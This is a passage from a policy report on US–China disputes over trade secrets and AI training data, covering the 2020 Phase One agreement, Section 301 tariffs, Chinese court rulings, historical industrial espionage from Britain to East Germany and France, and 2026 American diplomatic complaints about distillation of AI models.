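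In March 2018 the United States did bring a related complaint to the WTO, challenging Chinese licensing rules that put foreign patent holders at a disadvantage. China revised some of the rules a year later, and Washington let the case lapse. A secret break-in is much harder to bring before a WTO panel because, unlike those published rules, it has to be proved to exist.

### The Section 301 investigation and the tariffs

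Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate another country's trade practices and retaliate without an international ruling. USTR opened an investigation of China in August 2017 and published its findings the following March. It concluded that China pressured foreign companies to hand over technology, restricted the terms on which they could license it, steered Chinese firms towards buying foreign companies, and conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks.

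USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) lists the stages in which the tariffs were imposed. In July and August 2018, the United States put a 25 percent duty on about $50 billion of yearly imports from China. After China retaliated, the United States added a 10 percent duty on another $200 billion, then raised it to 25 percent in May 2019 when talks stalled. It imposed a further round that September. In return for the 2020 agreement, the United States cut the September duty from 15 to 7.5 percent and shelved another planned increase. The earlier duties stayed in place, so about $370 billion of imports still faced extra duties.

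These tariffs were a much larger penalty than the handful of earlier indictments, but they were poorly targeted at hacking. They responded to all four complaints together, so China could not tell how much relief it would get for stopping one. They also fell on exporters of furniture and machinery who had stolen nothing. A penalty that stays in place whether or not China steals does not discourage the next theft; only the threat of new tariffs or a real prospect of removing the old ones can. Removal has become harder because some American businesses now want the protection. Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports that USTR continued the original duties on $50 billion of goods at their request.

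### What the agreement requires of China

The *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020) has seven articles on trade secrets. Officials called the deal "Phase One" because they expected more to follow.

Chinese law had been aimed at business "operators". In Article 1.3, China agreed to define that term to include all individuals, groups and legal persons, so a former employee or a freelance hacker can be liable. Article 1.4 required China to add "electronic intrusions" to its list of forbidden acts, along with breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break it.

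Article 1.5 shifts the burden of proof in civil cases. Normally the owner of a secret has to prove that the defendant took it, which is hard when the evidence is in the defendant's files. Under the agreement, the owner can instead show that the defendant had "access or opportunity" to obtain the secret and used information that is materially the same. The defendant then has to show that it did not misappropriate the secret. Article 1.6 treats the use or attempted use of a claimed secret as an "urgent situation", in which a court may order the defendant to stop before trial.

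Articles 1.7 and 1.8 deal with criminal cases. China had to stop requiring trade secret owners to prove actual losses before the police could open an investigation. Until it changed the law, it had to count repair costs, such as the cost of making computers secure again, as losses. It also had to provide criminal penalties for wilful theft, including by "physical or electronic intrusion for an unlawful purpose".

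Foreign companies had long complained that Chinese regulators demanded technical details and passed them to competitors. In Article 1.9, China agreed to prohibit officials from making such disclosures, request no more information than it needed, and keep outside experts with competing interests from seeing it. But the article applies only to information that a company submits in official proceedings. It would protect an AI developer that described its training data to a Chinese regulator, but not one whose data a Chinese agency had stolen.

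Most of the obligations formally apply to both countries, but the text sets out specific changes only for China. In five of the seven articles, the United States affirmed that its existing law was equivalent.

### How a dispute proceeds

The agreement set up a procedure for complaints that either government can use:

1. The complaining government sends a written "appeal" to a special office in the other government. The appeal is confidential and need not identify the company affected.
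2. The accused government has 10 working days to assess it. Officials from both sides have 21 days from its receipt to reach a settlement.
3. If they fail, a deputy US trade representative and a Chinese vice-minister have until day 45.
4. The complaining side can then take the matter to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier, who must meet within 30 days. Either of them can skip straight to this step in an urgent case.
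5. If that meeting fails, the governments consult on how to respond to the losses. If they still disagree, the complaining side may suspend one of its obligations or take a proportionate measure of its own, such as a tariff.
6. The accused government may not retaliate if it considers that the other side acted in good faith. If it sees bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement, which takes 60 days' notice.

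No judge or panel ever decides who is right. This has some advantages in hacking cases, because American officials can act within about three months and can rely on intelligence that they would never show a tribunal. But the accuser judges its own case, so China can dismiss the result as a pretext for tariffs, and other governments have no neutral finding to unite behind. The rule against retaliation is also weak, because it applies only if the accused government concedes that its accuser acted in good faith.

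Because appeals are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether either government has made much use of them.

### What China changed

The table sets China's main legal changes against the complaints in USTR's 2026 report.

| Commitment | What China did | What USTR still objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all offenders and electronic intrusion | Amended its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in April 2019 | A further amendment in 2025 did not raise administrative penalties |
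| Shift the burden of proof | The same 2019 amendment, and a Supreme People's Court interpretation in 2020 | Companies report heavy demands for evidence and little access to the other side's documents |
| Make prosecution easier | Amended its Criminal Law and revised the standards for prosecution | A 2025 interpretation requires proof of losses or illegal gains |
| Stop officials disclosing secrets | Provisions in several laws | China never finalised guidance that it drafted in August 2020 |

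The 2025 interpretation may not be a clear breach of Article 1.7, since an owner who can show the thief's gains does not have to show a loss. But it leaves a gap when someone has copied a secret and not yet earned anything from it.

China amended its competition law nine months before it signed the agreement. Mark Cohen, a lawyer who took part in US–China talks in 2016, uses "regifting" to describe a government offering as a concession something it already does. His example in China IPR's *Regifting, Signaling, and Implementation* (2026) is the early court order, which Chinese judges had granted to the drug company Eli Lilly well before the deal. The 2019 amendment is more ambiguous because it came after nine months of tariffs and in the middle of the negotiations, so American pressure may have produced it before there was an agreement to implement. Cohen's chart, China IPR's *Comparing IP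 Commitments and Implementation* (2026), describes foreign companies' use of the civil trade-secret reforms as limited.

### Whether the courts enforce the rules

Shifting the burden of proof evidently did not make trade-secret cases easy to win in the agreement's early years. Plaintiffs won only about 15 percent of them at the Beijing Intellectual Property Court between 2021 and October 2023, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), a legal guide. In Chinese patent cases, they won around 65 percent of the time.

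More recent judgments look better for trade secret owners. Zhao (2026), in *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)*, analysed 11 published appeals that China's highest court decided in 2025. In five, the court found for the owner after a lower court had rejected the claim. In four more, it raised the damages, once from 12.8 million to 382 million yuan. The median award was 50.3 million yuan (about $7 million), compared with 1.84 million in the previous year's published cases.

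One of these cases involved AI training data. The former chief technology officer of a company that made fingertip-recognition software set up a competitor, which soon launched a product using his old employer's source code and training data. The first court found too little evidence of misappropriation, but the Supreme People's Court compared the two products using its own testing method, reversed the decision, and held five defendants liable. It awarded 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), the smallest sum among the 11 cases.

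Zhao, a partner at a Beijing law firm, sees a systematic shift towards stronger protection. Cohen is "cautiously optimistic" but gives several reasons for doubt in China IPR's *Analyzing Trade Secret Protections* (2026). The court stopped accepting ordinary trade-secret cases in 2023, so those it decided in 2025 were unusually difficult ones left over from before then. It published only 11 of 51. Most appeared shortly before a planned summit between Trump and Xi and during an American investigation of China's compliance, so Beijing may have been sending Washington a signal. None of the 11 appears to involve a foreign party. Nine concerned former employees or executives, and computer intrusion is not among the categories of theft.

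Foreign owners sometimes win trade secret cases in China. China IP Law Update's *Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions an enzyme case in which the court protected trade secrets formed abroad. But these are disputes between companies, and a court can get much better at handling them without affecting what an intelligence service does.

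There is little evidence on theft itself. A USTR review in May 2024 found that the practices behind the tariffs had continued and in some cases worsened. The Washington think tank ITIF alleged continuing espionage campaigns in its *Comments to USTR Section 301 China’s Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025). USTR was reviewing its own tariffs and ITIF was arguing for action, so neither is neutral. There seems to be no count of intrusions around January 2020 comparable to FireEye's for 2015. But if the agreement had caused a large drop in intrusions, American officials would have had strong reason to publicize it.

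### The compliance investigation of October 2025

On 24 October 2025 USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept the 2020 agreement. The clearest shortfall was in purchases, not trade secrets. China had committed to buy more than $535 billion of American goods and services in 2020 and 2021, and by USTR's figures it fell more than $217 billion short. The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the gap to the pandemic. It also reports a view that the purchases helped China avoid harder questions about technology. USTR's 2026 report states that China had not carried out, or had only partly carried out, a number of its intellectual property commitments. *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the charge of non-compliance and told Washington not to "shift blame".

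The two governments agreed to a wider trade truce within a week of the investigation's start, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept the investigation open. Transport Topics' *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce* suggests that the probe could give Trump leverage in later talks.

USTR appears not to have announced a finding by early December 2026. American law generally allows 18 months for an investigation about a trade agreement, which would put the deadline in April 2027. In November 2026, USTR ruled on a different complaint, finding against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). China is among them and faces proposed extra duties of 15 to 20 percent, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) reports that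 the truce is due to end on 10 January 2027.

An unfinished investigation may be more useful to the US government in these talks than a finding it would have to act on. But leaving the investigation unfinished means that, almost seven years after signing the agreement, China has faced no publicly known penalty specifically for breaking the trade-secret rules.

### A worked example: 20,000 stolen answers

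Suppose an American developer pays experts $2 million to write 20,000 answers to hard tax and medical questions, and stores the answers on a private server. An intruder copies them. Eight months later, a Chinese company releases a model that is unusually good at answering the same questions.

The agreement almost certainly covers the answers. The tax rules in them are public, but under Article 39 a collection can be secret even if its parts are known. The agreement's own definition of confidential business information is broader still, and includes anything of commercial value whose disclosure would probably do serious competitive harm. Copying the file from a server is an electronic intrusion. (If the company had instead put the questions to the developer's model and kept the replies, it would be much less clear that it had taken a secret.)

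To win in a Chinese court, the developer would first have to show that it had protected the file, for instance by restricting access and having the experts sign confidentiality agreements. The Chinese company would then have to show that the answers were generally known or readily accessible, which it probably couldn't do.

Connecting the company to the theft is harder. In the fingertip case the defendant's founder had worked for the victim, so access was obvious. Here the developer's logs might lead only to a rented computer in a third country. The burden of proof shifts once the owner shows access, but in a hacking case the owner can't show it. The agreement also accepts "other evidence" of misappropriation, and a judge would have to decide how much is enough.

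The developer also can't see the company's training data, only its model. If the developer planted a few invented court cases among the answers, the new model might cite them. That would be good but not conclusive evidence, because the developer trained its own model on the same answers. The Chinese company could reply that it got the invented cases by distilling the developer's model.

If the burden of proof did shift, it would help the developer a lot, because the accused company would have to explain where its data came from, perhaps with invoices from a data supplier. Refusing would be risky, since the Supreme People's Court raised damages in several of the 2025 cases because defendants had withheld records. Even so, an award like the one in the fingertip case would cover about 3.5 percent of what the answers cost. A criminal complaint would also be difficult, because the developer still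 has its data and would struggle to quantify its loss.

If the intruder worked for China's Ministry of State Security, the developer would have little chance of winning in a Chinese court and would need the US government to complain on its behalf. American officials could argue that China had failed to provide "effective enforcement" against misappropriation. China could deny the hacking. Alternatively, it could point out that Article 1.8 only requires it to punish intrusion committed "for an unlawful purpose", and that Chinese law authorises its intelligence agencies to collect information.

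## Earlier industrial espionage, and when copying states began to protect secrets

Countries have tended to guard their own secrets as soon as they had any, but they have been much slower to stop taking other people's. This history only partly supports the view that a government will accept limits on copying once its own companies would lose from unrestricted copying. People who hold this view argue that interests change before norms do. They usually cite the United States, which copied British machines and books when it was young and now demands protection for its own secrets. They also find China hopeful, because it has more technology to protect than it did in 2015 and its courts now seem readier to punish companies that steal each other's secrets.

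### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

England once copied other countries' trades. Its monarchs granted monopolies to foreign craftsmen who brought new trades with them, according to Garmon's *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures*. By the eighteenth century, other countries wanted Britain's skills. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, born near Manchester, spent decades collecting English industrial secrets and recruiting English workmen for the French government.

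*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 to stop artisans and machines from leaving the country. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, sets out the main penalties.

| Year of act | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1719 | Enticing workers in wool, metal or clockmaking to go abroad | Up to £100 and three months in prison |
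| 1750 | Enticing workers in any manufacture | £500 per worker and a year in prison; £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence |
| 1750 | Exporting tools for making wool or silk | £200 and loss of the tools |
| 1774 to 1786 | Exporting machines, models or plans for cotton, steel or iron manufacture | Similar to those for wool and silk tools |

Artisans who had already left Britain also forfeited their property and their right to inherit there if they ignored a British ambassador's warning to return within six months. Around 1720, such warnings brought workers back from France. But they were directed at Britain's own subjects and did not depend on the French government's agreement.

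People often evaded the bans. Garmon describes emigrants travelling under false names and smugglers labelling dismantled machines as farm equipment. Six government departments shared enforcement and disagreed about who counted as an artisan. Customs officers often couldn't tell whether parts found in bales of cotton belonged to a forbidden machine. Between 1783 and 1812 more than 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States, many of them skilled textile workers.

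Witnesses before Parliament in the 1820s disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. London engineers thought the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manchester manufacturers replied that even a model was not enough, and that a copier needed a full-size machine. One millwright said the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". The comparison with AI therefore calls for caution, because using a stolen dataset probably takes less of its maker's know-how than using a spinning machine did.

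Parliament lifted the ban on emigrating artisans in 1824 and ended the remaining controls on machines in 1843. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Many industrialists also disliked a law that limited their market, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Manufacturers who used the machines wanted them kept at home, while those who built them wanted to sell them abroad. Britain was still the leading industrial power when it gave up the bans, so having valuable technology was not enough to make its government keep protecting it.

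### Samuel Slater and official American copying

Americans had good reason to evade the British laws, and their governments helped them. In October 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague for building a carding machine, which prepares cotton for spinning. Samuel Slater, a young man who had trained in an English cotton mill, read about the award in a newspaper and decided to emigrate. According to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*, he left England in 1789 disguised as a farmer.

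Slater carried no drawings. According to Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*, he had memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame. That December he offered his services to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant who had been trying to get a mill working, and a year later the two produced the first machine-spun cotton yarn of its kind in the United States. By then Arkwright's patents had expired or been annulled and any English manufacturer could use the design, so the British ban protected a national advantage rather than an inventor's property.

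The new federal government supported copying more directly. Tench Coxe, later the second-ranking official at the Treasury, sent an agent to England to make models of factory equipment, but the British authorities discovered the agent, who fled to France. Coxe also paid for an English weaver, George Parkinson, to cross the Atlantic in exchange for models of Arkwright's machines. Alexander Hamilton's Treasury then subsidised Parkinson's living expenses, and Thomas Jefferson's State Department granted him a patent in March 1791.

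Jefferson was uneasy about this because he feared a diplomatic dispute, and he preferred to help artisans' families rather than the artisans themselves. Hamilton had fewer doubts. He wrote his *Report on Manufactures* of December 1791 to help make the country independent of foreign suppliers, especially for military needs. In a draft that Garmon quotes, he wrote that every independent nation had the right to pursue its own interest "where not restrained by Treaty". By that standard, Britain's domestic laws did not bind Americans, and the two countries had no treaty on the subject.

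Pennsylvania's experience suggests that a state with secrets to protect may still copy those of others. In 1783 Joseph Hague, apparently John's brother, acquired several spinning and carding machines that had probably been smuggled out of Liverpool. Nobody in Philadelphia managed to assemble them properly, and in 1787 they went back to England, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 20*. The local society for promoting manufactures then asked the state to ban the export of such machines. The state did so in March 1788, six months before it rewarded John Hague for copying one. Pennsylvania thus had something to protect almost at once, and it adopted much the same law as Britain while paying for more British technology.

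American copying of British machines stopped being an international problem mainly because Britain lifted its ban on exporting them. Congress did become more generous to foreign inventors, but grudgingly. From 1836 a British subject could get an American patent for $500, while an American paid $30.

### Foreign authors and the copyright act of 1891

The American record on books fits the argument better. The first federal copyright act, in 1790, protected American authors and expressly allowed publishers to reprint foreign works without permission. This gave printers free material and readers cheap books, and for the next century British authors had no right to payment for most of their American sales.

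In 1837 the Kentucky senator Henry Clay presented a petition from British authors and proposed a bill to protect their work in the United States, but Congress did not pass it. Charles Dickens argued for international copyright during his American tour of 1842, and several newspapers attacked him as greedy. Britain also offered reciprocity through laws of 1838 and 1844, which let it protect authors from any country that protected British ones. Britain and the United States signed a copyright treaty in 1853, but the Senate never approved it.

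By then some American authors had a lot to gain from a deal. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold over a million copies in Britain soon after it appeared in 1852, mostly in editions that earned her nothing. But the American publishers, printers and papermakers who profited from cheap reprints had more influence in Congress than a few successful novelists. Opponents also made a serious public argument that expensive books would hold back education in a young country.

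For several decades the larger American publishers limited the damage through a norm called the "courtesy of the trade", which had no legal force. The first publisher to announce an edition of a British book could expect the others not to print their own, and often paid the author for early proofs. The norm worked among established companies because they expected to deal with one another again and could retaliate by reprinting a rival's authors. It broke down in the 1870s, when newcomers that had no authors of their own to lose began to sell British novels for 10 or 20 cents.

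Without the custom, the established publishers now wanted a law to protect their investment in British books. American authors had long complained that publishers had little reason to pay them a royalty when they could print an English novel without paying one. Authors founded the American Copyright League in 1883, and publishers organised their own league in 1887. The typesetters' unions, which feared losing work to British printers, came to support the bill when its sponsors promised that protected books would have to be typeset in the United States.

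President Benjamin Harrison signed the act in March 1891. It protected foreign authors only if their own countries protected Americans, and Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland qualified that July. The typesetting rule still left many British authors unprotected, because a separate American printing was too expensive for a book with modest sales. The rule survived in some form until 1986, and the United States did not join the main international copyright treaty, the Berne Convention of 1886, until 1989.

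Foreign protest seems to have mattered less than this change in American interests. The British had made roughly the same complaint for over fifty years, and when Congress acted, it wrote the law to suit American printers. The economic historian Zorina Khan concluded that the country benefited from piracy and that its copyright law followed its economic development. Still, the protests had some effect. Britain's standing offer gave American authors a market to gain, and campaigners at home took up the charge of theft. The poet James Russell Lowell, a president of the authors' league, wrote verses for the cause invoking the Ten Commandments.

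Even this favourable case took 101 years. The bargain was also easier to make for copyright than it would be for secrets, because infringement is easier to detect. A pirated novel contains the author's words and has a publisher's name on the cover, so a British author could see whether Americans were honouring the bargain and sue if they weren't. Stolen training data is much harder to detect in a finished model. Distillation is closer to book piracy, since model output is also on sale. But a student model rarely reproduces its teacher's answers word for word, so infringement would still be harder to prove than it was in 1891.

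### What East Germany gained by spying

A norm against theft has to outweigh what a state gains by stealing, which is unknown in most cases. East Germany is an exception because much of the foreign intelligence database kept by its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017, revised 2020), Glitz and Meyersson used the database to estimate how much industrial spying helped East Germany keep up with West Germany.

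The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. The entries give the date, the source and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM", but don't include the stolen documents. After evaluating the material, the Stasi passed it to state-run companies and research institutes, some of which also placed orders for material they wanted. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material on it in 1988.

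Glitz and Meyersson matched the keywords to 16 industries and measured each industry's total factor productivity, or how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. In their main analysis, they tested whether industries that received more stolen information relative to their output over three years closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They controlled for patenting, the initial gap, lasting differences between industries and events that affected all industries in the same year.

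The Stasi might have targeted industries that were going to catch up with West Germany anyway, and this was the main potential source of bias in the estimated effect of espionage. To reduce it, the researchers looked separately at information from informants already in place in 1970 and at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both approaches gave larger estimates than the main one. The stolen information also did not consistently predict the productivity of 18 other countries relative to West Germany, which supports the main finding because East Germany wasn't sharing its secrets with them.

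In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) restates this as productivity about 15 percent higher with spying than without, and estimates the benefit at roughly €10 billion a year. The 2017 version implied a gain of only about 6 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

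These gains did not make East Germany a leader. By the 2017 figures, its industry was about 35 percent as productive as West Germany's in 1989, and without the gains that ratio would have been 13.3 percent lower, or about 30 percent. But the spying was cheap compared with its benefit. The service's last head put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 13.5 million West German marks plus 17.5 million East German ones, while the 2017 paper estimated the benefit at about 7.3 billion West German marks. The budget figure probably leaves out large costs, such as adapting factories, but total costs would have to be hundreds of times the budget to cancel the gain. In the earlier model of gain and penalty, the cost of the attempt would barely affect such a state's decision.

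Most of the benefit came from a few items. Of the pieces it graded, the Stasi rated only 2.8 percent "very valuable", and these had by far the strongest measured effect on productivity. Items rated low value also seemed to help, and by more than those rated average, so either the grades or the estimates are noisy. If AI data is similar, a state could give up most of its thefts and keep most of the gain, and the drop in intrusions would make a norm look effective.

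Spying also helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could use what they received. In the 2017 version, the estimated effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps to West Germany as in the quarter with the largest, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Soviet Union, by contrast, often had trouble using what it stole, and its acquisitions tended to lead to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

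This complicates the view that states stop copying as they catch up. A country that is catching up has more to protect, which should make it more interested in mutual restraint, but it also becomes better at using what it steals. The East German results can't show which effect is stronger, because East Germany never had much that West German companies wanted. They do suggest that a state is hardest to persuade when it is close behind the leader but has not yet caught up.

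The study also found that industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents, which suggests that spying displaced some of East Germany's own research. In the 2017 simulation, East Germans would have patented more without the spying, and this would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. Patents are an imperfect measure, since an engineer who spends a year making a stolen design work has nothing new to patent. Still, diplomats can use the finding to appeal to the copying state's own interest, and it is consistent with the Shanghai researchers' warning about distillation.

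East Germany was a planned economy under a Western trade embargo, and it could not legally buy much of the technology it stole. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that the embargo made spying more attractive relative to research. A country with better access to foreign technology would probably gain less from theft, so the East German figures are a poor guide to exactly how much a Chinese AI developer gains.

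### France's spying on its allies' companies

A state with its own technology to protect can still steal from others, as France did in the 1980s. France built its own nuclear reactors, airliners and high-speed trains, had helped to found the international system for protecting patents and copyright, and was an American ally. Yet Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, later said openly that he had set up a unit to collect economic and technological secrets, including from American companies. He argued that France and the United States were allies in military and diplomatic matters but competitors in business.

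In 1990 the French magazine *L'Express* reported that France's foreign intelligence service had placed agents in the European offices of IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning. Some of the material reportedly went to Bull, a struggling state-owned French computer maker. In 1993 American newspapers described a leaked French document that listed dozens of American companies as targets, and the aerospace company Hughes withdrew from that year's Paris Air Show.

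The United States complained, but it did not impose anything like the tariffs it later used against China. France made its own accusation in 1995, when it asked several Americans, including diplomats, to leave over alleged CIA spying on its trade policy. American officials distinguish such spying for the government from theft for companies, as they later did with China. Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defence secretary, said in 2014 that the French were second only to the Chinese in their ability to steal American technology. France endorsed the G20 rule against commercial hacking in 2015, but there is no public measure of whether its behaviour changed.

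France's wealth didn't stop it from stealing secrets because wealth is spread unevenly across industries. A country can lead in trains and lag in computers, so its government may defend one industry's secrets while stealing for the other. France also had little to gain from mutual restraint if, as Washington said, American spies weren't stealing for American companies. The American copyright campaign succeeded when people who lost from copying outweighed those in the same trade who gained from it. For AI training data, a comparable change would come if China's leading developers feared losing their own data more than they valued access to American data and model output.

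## American appeals to China over model output in 2026

The State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with China in April 2026, and American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese side defended the practice and made no concrete commitment. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November, and press accounts of what they agreed mention no promise about distillation or training data. These appeals achieved little, but Washington addressed most of its public statements to other audiences, so it tested direct appeals less thoroughly than the number of accusations suggests.

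| Date | American step | Audience | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | White House memo on distillation | US government agencies | "Baseless allegations" |
| 24 April | State Department cable | Governments worldwide, with a separate message for Beijing | "Groundless" |
| May | Trump raises hacking and spying in Beijing | Xi | Xi raises American hacking |
| July | Commerce officials raise model output in Chengdu | Chinese regulators | Open to acting on intellectual property theft, but no commitment |
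| 8 September | Advisory naming six Chinese companies | US companies | Rejection, an offer of talks and a threat of countermeasures |

### The April memo and the cable to embassies

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo on what he called adversarial distillation. Asia Times quotes his claim that entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities" from American models. He named no companies, as Defense One (2026) points out, although Anthropic and OpenAI had named some in February. He announced no sanctions but, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, directed agencies to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences, and explore ways to hold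 the foreign actors accountable.

Kratsios also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI ecosystem, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese critique of the American campaign. So his complaint was about covert, unauthorised copying. Most Chinese replies since then have defended distillation itself, which he had not criticised.

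The next day, in a cable that Reuters saw, the State Department told diplomats around the world to discuss the "extraction and distillation" of American models with their host governments (Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, 2026). The department had also sent Beijing a separate request for a demarche, a formal diplomatic message to another government. This was the first known appeal of the year to China itself, but its text is not public, so it is unclear whether the United States asked for anything specific.

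The cable gave other governments their own reasons to be wary of Chinese models. The State Department warned that models made by covert distillation seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but perform worse overall, and that their makers deliberately remove security protections. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Appealing to self-interest was a sensible way to approach emerging economies, which have tended to treat commercial theft as a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. But the warning is in tension with the charge of theft, because American developers have lost less if the copies are poor. An American official later told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Both claims can be true, since a copy can narrow a gap without closing it, but a foreign official who hears both may wonder how good the Chinese models are.

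China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "baseless allegations" and said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to GMA Network. It also described the claims of theft as deliberate attacks on China's progress in AI. DeepSeek had earlier issued a narrower denial, saying that it trained its V3 model on data collected from the web and did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI's models.

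### The Beijing summit and Trump's remarks on spying

Trump visited Xi in Beijing three weeks after the memo. According to The Next Web's account of each side's aims, the United States wanted China to stop distilling American models, smuggling American chips and adapting openly released American models for military use. China wanted looser technology controls, fewer limits on investment, and the removal of more than 1,000 Chinese companies from American trade blacklists.

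Neither side seems to have made progress on these aims. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump's comments suggested that he and Xi had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. The only announced result came on 19 May, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, but gave no date for them (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

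Trump did raise hacking and spying. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) reports what he told reporters on the flight home. Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China, and Trump agreed with him, saying "what they do, we do too" and "We spy like hell on them too." He also recalled telling Xi that the United States did a lot to China that China didn't know about. When a reporter mentioned Chinese intrusions into American power and water systems, which US officials have described for years, Trump said he would like to see the evidence but that it was very possible.

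CSIS called Trump's remark a surprising concession for a sitting president, because it put American and Chinese hacking on the same level. Under the 2015 agreement, an American president could admit to security spying and still object to theft to benefit companies, roughly as Obama did. But Trump did not distinguish between the two or deny that the United States hacks for commercial gain, so a Chinese official could quote "what they do, we do too" in reply to a complaint about any kind of hacking, including the theft of a private dataset.

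The remarks probably did less harm to the complaint about distillation, because Chinese officials defend distillation as ordinary engineering and so don't need to excuse it by pointing to American espionage.

### The exchange in Chengdu

The most informative exchange of the year took place in July, when US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Neither government announced what the officials had said about distillation. A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, revealed it on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

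According to three people familiar with the discussions, the Americans said they were concerned that Chinese developers were collecting the output of leading American models, and warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to one American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development, said it was open to acting where the conduct constituted intellectual property theft, and made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

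The American officials in Chengdu used milder language than Washington had used in public. Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of running campaigns "to steal American AI", whereas the officials said that some activities could be theft. Their wording was more accurate, given how unsettled the law is, but it also made the complaint easier to deflect, because the Chinese officials could agree that theft is wrong without agreeing that any had taken place.

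Suppose the Americans had followed up with evidence that one company had opened 500 accounts under false names and used them to extract a model's hidden reasoning. A Chinese regulator who wanted to help could investigate the company for fraud or trade secret theft. A regulator who didn't want to help could reply that false names break the provider's terms of service, and that China will act once a court finds that the company stole something. The Chengdu offer is consistent with both responses. It requires nothing of China until somebody decides what counts as theft, and reports of the exchange don't describe any process for deciding.

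Before the 2015 agreement, by contrast, China denied that its government was hacking companies, which made it easy to promise that it would not. In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended the technique itself, so a promise to restrict it would have contradicted their position.

The reply still went slightly further than anything China is known to have said in public. Chinese ministries have offered to talk about AI, but their statements in July and September did not mention acting against Chinese companies. Officials may have found it easier to admit in a private meeting that some conduct could be wrong, because they weren't answering an accusation in front of a domestic audience. However, the account of the reply comes from a single American source, who may have simplified it or left out qualifications, so it is only limited evidence.

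### China's public answers

In late July, after reports that American officials were considering sanctions over distillation, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the American approach "AI hegemony" (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones and that some led the world in certain fields. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off access to openly released Chinese models.

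The ministry repeated and hardened this position on 9 September, the day after three American agencies named six Chinese companies in their advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, but threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

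Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies, disguised routing of requests, or premium subscriptions shared among engineers. Stan argues that China gave a diplomatic answer to a technical document, and that such exchanges "never resolve anything".

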